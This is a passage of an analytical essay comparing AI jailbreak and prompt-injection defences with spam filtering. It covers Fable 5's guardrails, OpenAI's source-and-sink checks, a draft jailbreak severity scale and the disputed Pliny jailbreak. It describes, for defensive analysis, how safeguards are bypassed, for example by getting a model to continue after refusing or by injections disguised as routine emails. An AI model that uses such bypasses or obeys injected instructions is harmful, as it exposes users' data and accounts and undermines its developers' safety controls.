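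Whether a prompt injector needs volume depends on the attack. An instruction hidden on a popular web page can collect small amounts of data from many people, while an email to an AI assistant that pays a company's invoices may need to succeed only once.

### Attackers who can go elsewhere

Spammers could reach a Gmail user's inbox only through Gmail's filter, and those it blocked could only write to other people. Prompt injectors face the same obstacle because they want to reach a particular user's data or accounts, so running a different model on their own computer doesn't help. They can look for victims with weaker assistants, as spammers could target mail domains with weak filters.

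A jailbreaker mostly doesn't care which model answers. If a guardrail blocks someone who then gets the same help from an open-weight model without safeguards, it has prevented almost nothing. Roughly, a successful block prevents

$$\text{help from the guarded model} - \text{help from the best alternative}$$

Suppose a guarded model could complete 80% of an attacker's tasks. Blocking the attacker would prevent only an eighth of the harm if the best freely available model could complete 70% of them, but three quarters if it could complete 20%.

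The value of Claude Fable 5's guardrails depends on whether attackers can get the same ability from another model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had in the Amazon researchers' report. Blocking that technique therefore probably took little away from attackers, and it caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers. But Anthropic also describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. A guardrail around that ability is much more useful, at least until an unrestricted model catches up, because the delay gives defenders time to fix their software.

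Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but intends to allow much of the vulnerability finding that those models can already do. The boundary therefore has to move as other models improve. Spam filters had no similar boundary, because a spam message was just as unwelcome no matter how many other ways there were to advertise.

### Advantages that mail filters lacked

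A guardrail can examine the model's answer as well as the request, so an attacker has to disguise both, whereas a mail filter could examine a message but not what the recipient did next. With prompt injection, software can also check the agent's actions, which can stop an attack even after it has worked on the model. OpenAI says an attack needs a source, such as a web page that can influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a stranger. Its Safe Url system checks whether the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. If so, the system either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

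A company that runs its own model can also use probes on the model's internal activations, whereas no mail provider could inspect a recipient's thoughts. A company that sells a detector for somebody else's model can't use these probes unless the model's owner gives it access.

Developers can also generate new attacks in bulk. In 2005, Lowd and Meek could automatically pad old spam, but they had no program like OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas, which invents new kinds of deception.

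These advantages make attacks harder but haven't stopped them. CNAS reports that in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing. Outsiders can automate their searches too. They need only one success to show that a system is vulnerable, while the developer has to find and fix many possible weaknesses.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

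Counting misses is a reasonable way to judge a spam filter because most missed messages do similar harm. A missed jailbreak may reveal something from a textbook, or it may help shut down a power grid. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

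Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the factor were five, a critical jailbreak would be as serious as 125 low ones, and a simple count of jailbreaks would mean very little. Assessors score each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences |
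| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it. The total could understate the severity of a secret, narrow technique that reveals one devastating flaw in widely used software. The developer may also have no quick fix, or the jailbreak may become more dangerous in combination with another.

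*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 because the same material appears in ordinary tutorials.

The capability score also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The scale therefore reflects whether attackers could get the same capability elsewhere, which a count of misses does not measure.

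Anthropic's scale doesn't cover biological weapons or prompt injection, and people still have to agree on the scores. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was about zero, so the bypass would be CJS-0. The US government considered the same report serious enough to restrict the model. Two weeks after the restriction, CNAS proposed that government agencies reproduce and assess reported jailbreaks. Its criteria are similar to Anthropic's, but it adds depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. Depth would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale, since a jailbreak that stops working after one reply is much less helpful for a long attack.

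### What counts as a jailbreak

Within days of Fable 5's release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around its safeguards and posted screenshots as evidence. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several cooperating AI agents and reported getting useful information about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Schneier (2026) accepted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed.

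Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. According to Anthropic, Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, but the separate classifiers that protect against the worst dangers were still working. The company said a real jailbreak would have to get past those classifiers and provide meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

 

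Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* argues that such disputes arise because companies usually use "jailbreak" to mean a complete and reliable bypass of every filter, while researchers mean any method that produces restricted output, even occasionally. Anthropic doesn't always use the word that strictly. In its June 30 announcement, it also counted "minor" jailbreaks, which unblock only requests that are probably harmless, and "narrow" ones, which unblock one specific harmful behaviour.

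The definition affected what the government did about the Amazon report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. CNAS notes that officials instead emphasised the report's source, a "highly credible trusted partner". Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) says the planned industry standard focuses on a jailbreak's results rather than on whether one is possible. Results are a better basis for a decision, because some jailbreak is nearly always possible, but judging them requires evidence about harm that the public often can't see.

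### Prompt injection as a scam

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, in which an attacker deceives people into handing over information or access. The restructuring email, for example, worked by looking like a normal request from a colleague, with no strange code or suspicious padding. OpenAI argues that a classifier placed in front of an agent usually misses such attacks because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

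A company expects some customers to lie to its support staff about missing refunds, so it limits how much money each employee can give away. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same limits a human employee would have in its position. Spam filtering offers less guidance on setting such limits because it is mainly used to block messages.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which can't reliably separate a user's instructions from an attacker's. People can learn to spot scams, but they can't train the model, so The Decoder worries that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. OpenAI does advise users to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions such as "take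 whatever action is needed".

The objection is right about who has to fix the problem, but limits on what agents can do are useful whether the weakness is human or technical, and setting them is the developer's job. A technical weakness also has one advantage for the developer, because a single update can make every copy of an agent more resistant, while a company has to train its employees one by one.

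Attackers also benefit from the similarity between copies of an agent. An injection that fools one copy will probably fool many others in the same situation, whereas a scam that fools one employee may not fool the next. An attacker can also open an account and test injections in advance, as a spammer could test messages against a shared filter. Spam therefore remains the better model for how attackers test a message and reuse it on a large scale, although scams are the better model for what a deceived agent can do and how to limit the damage.
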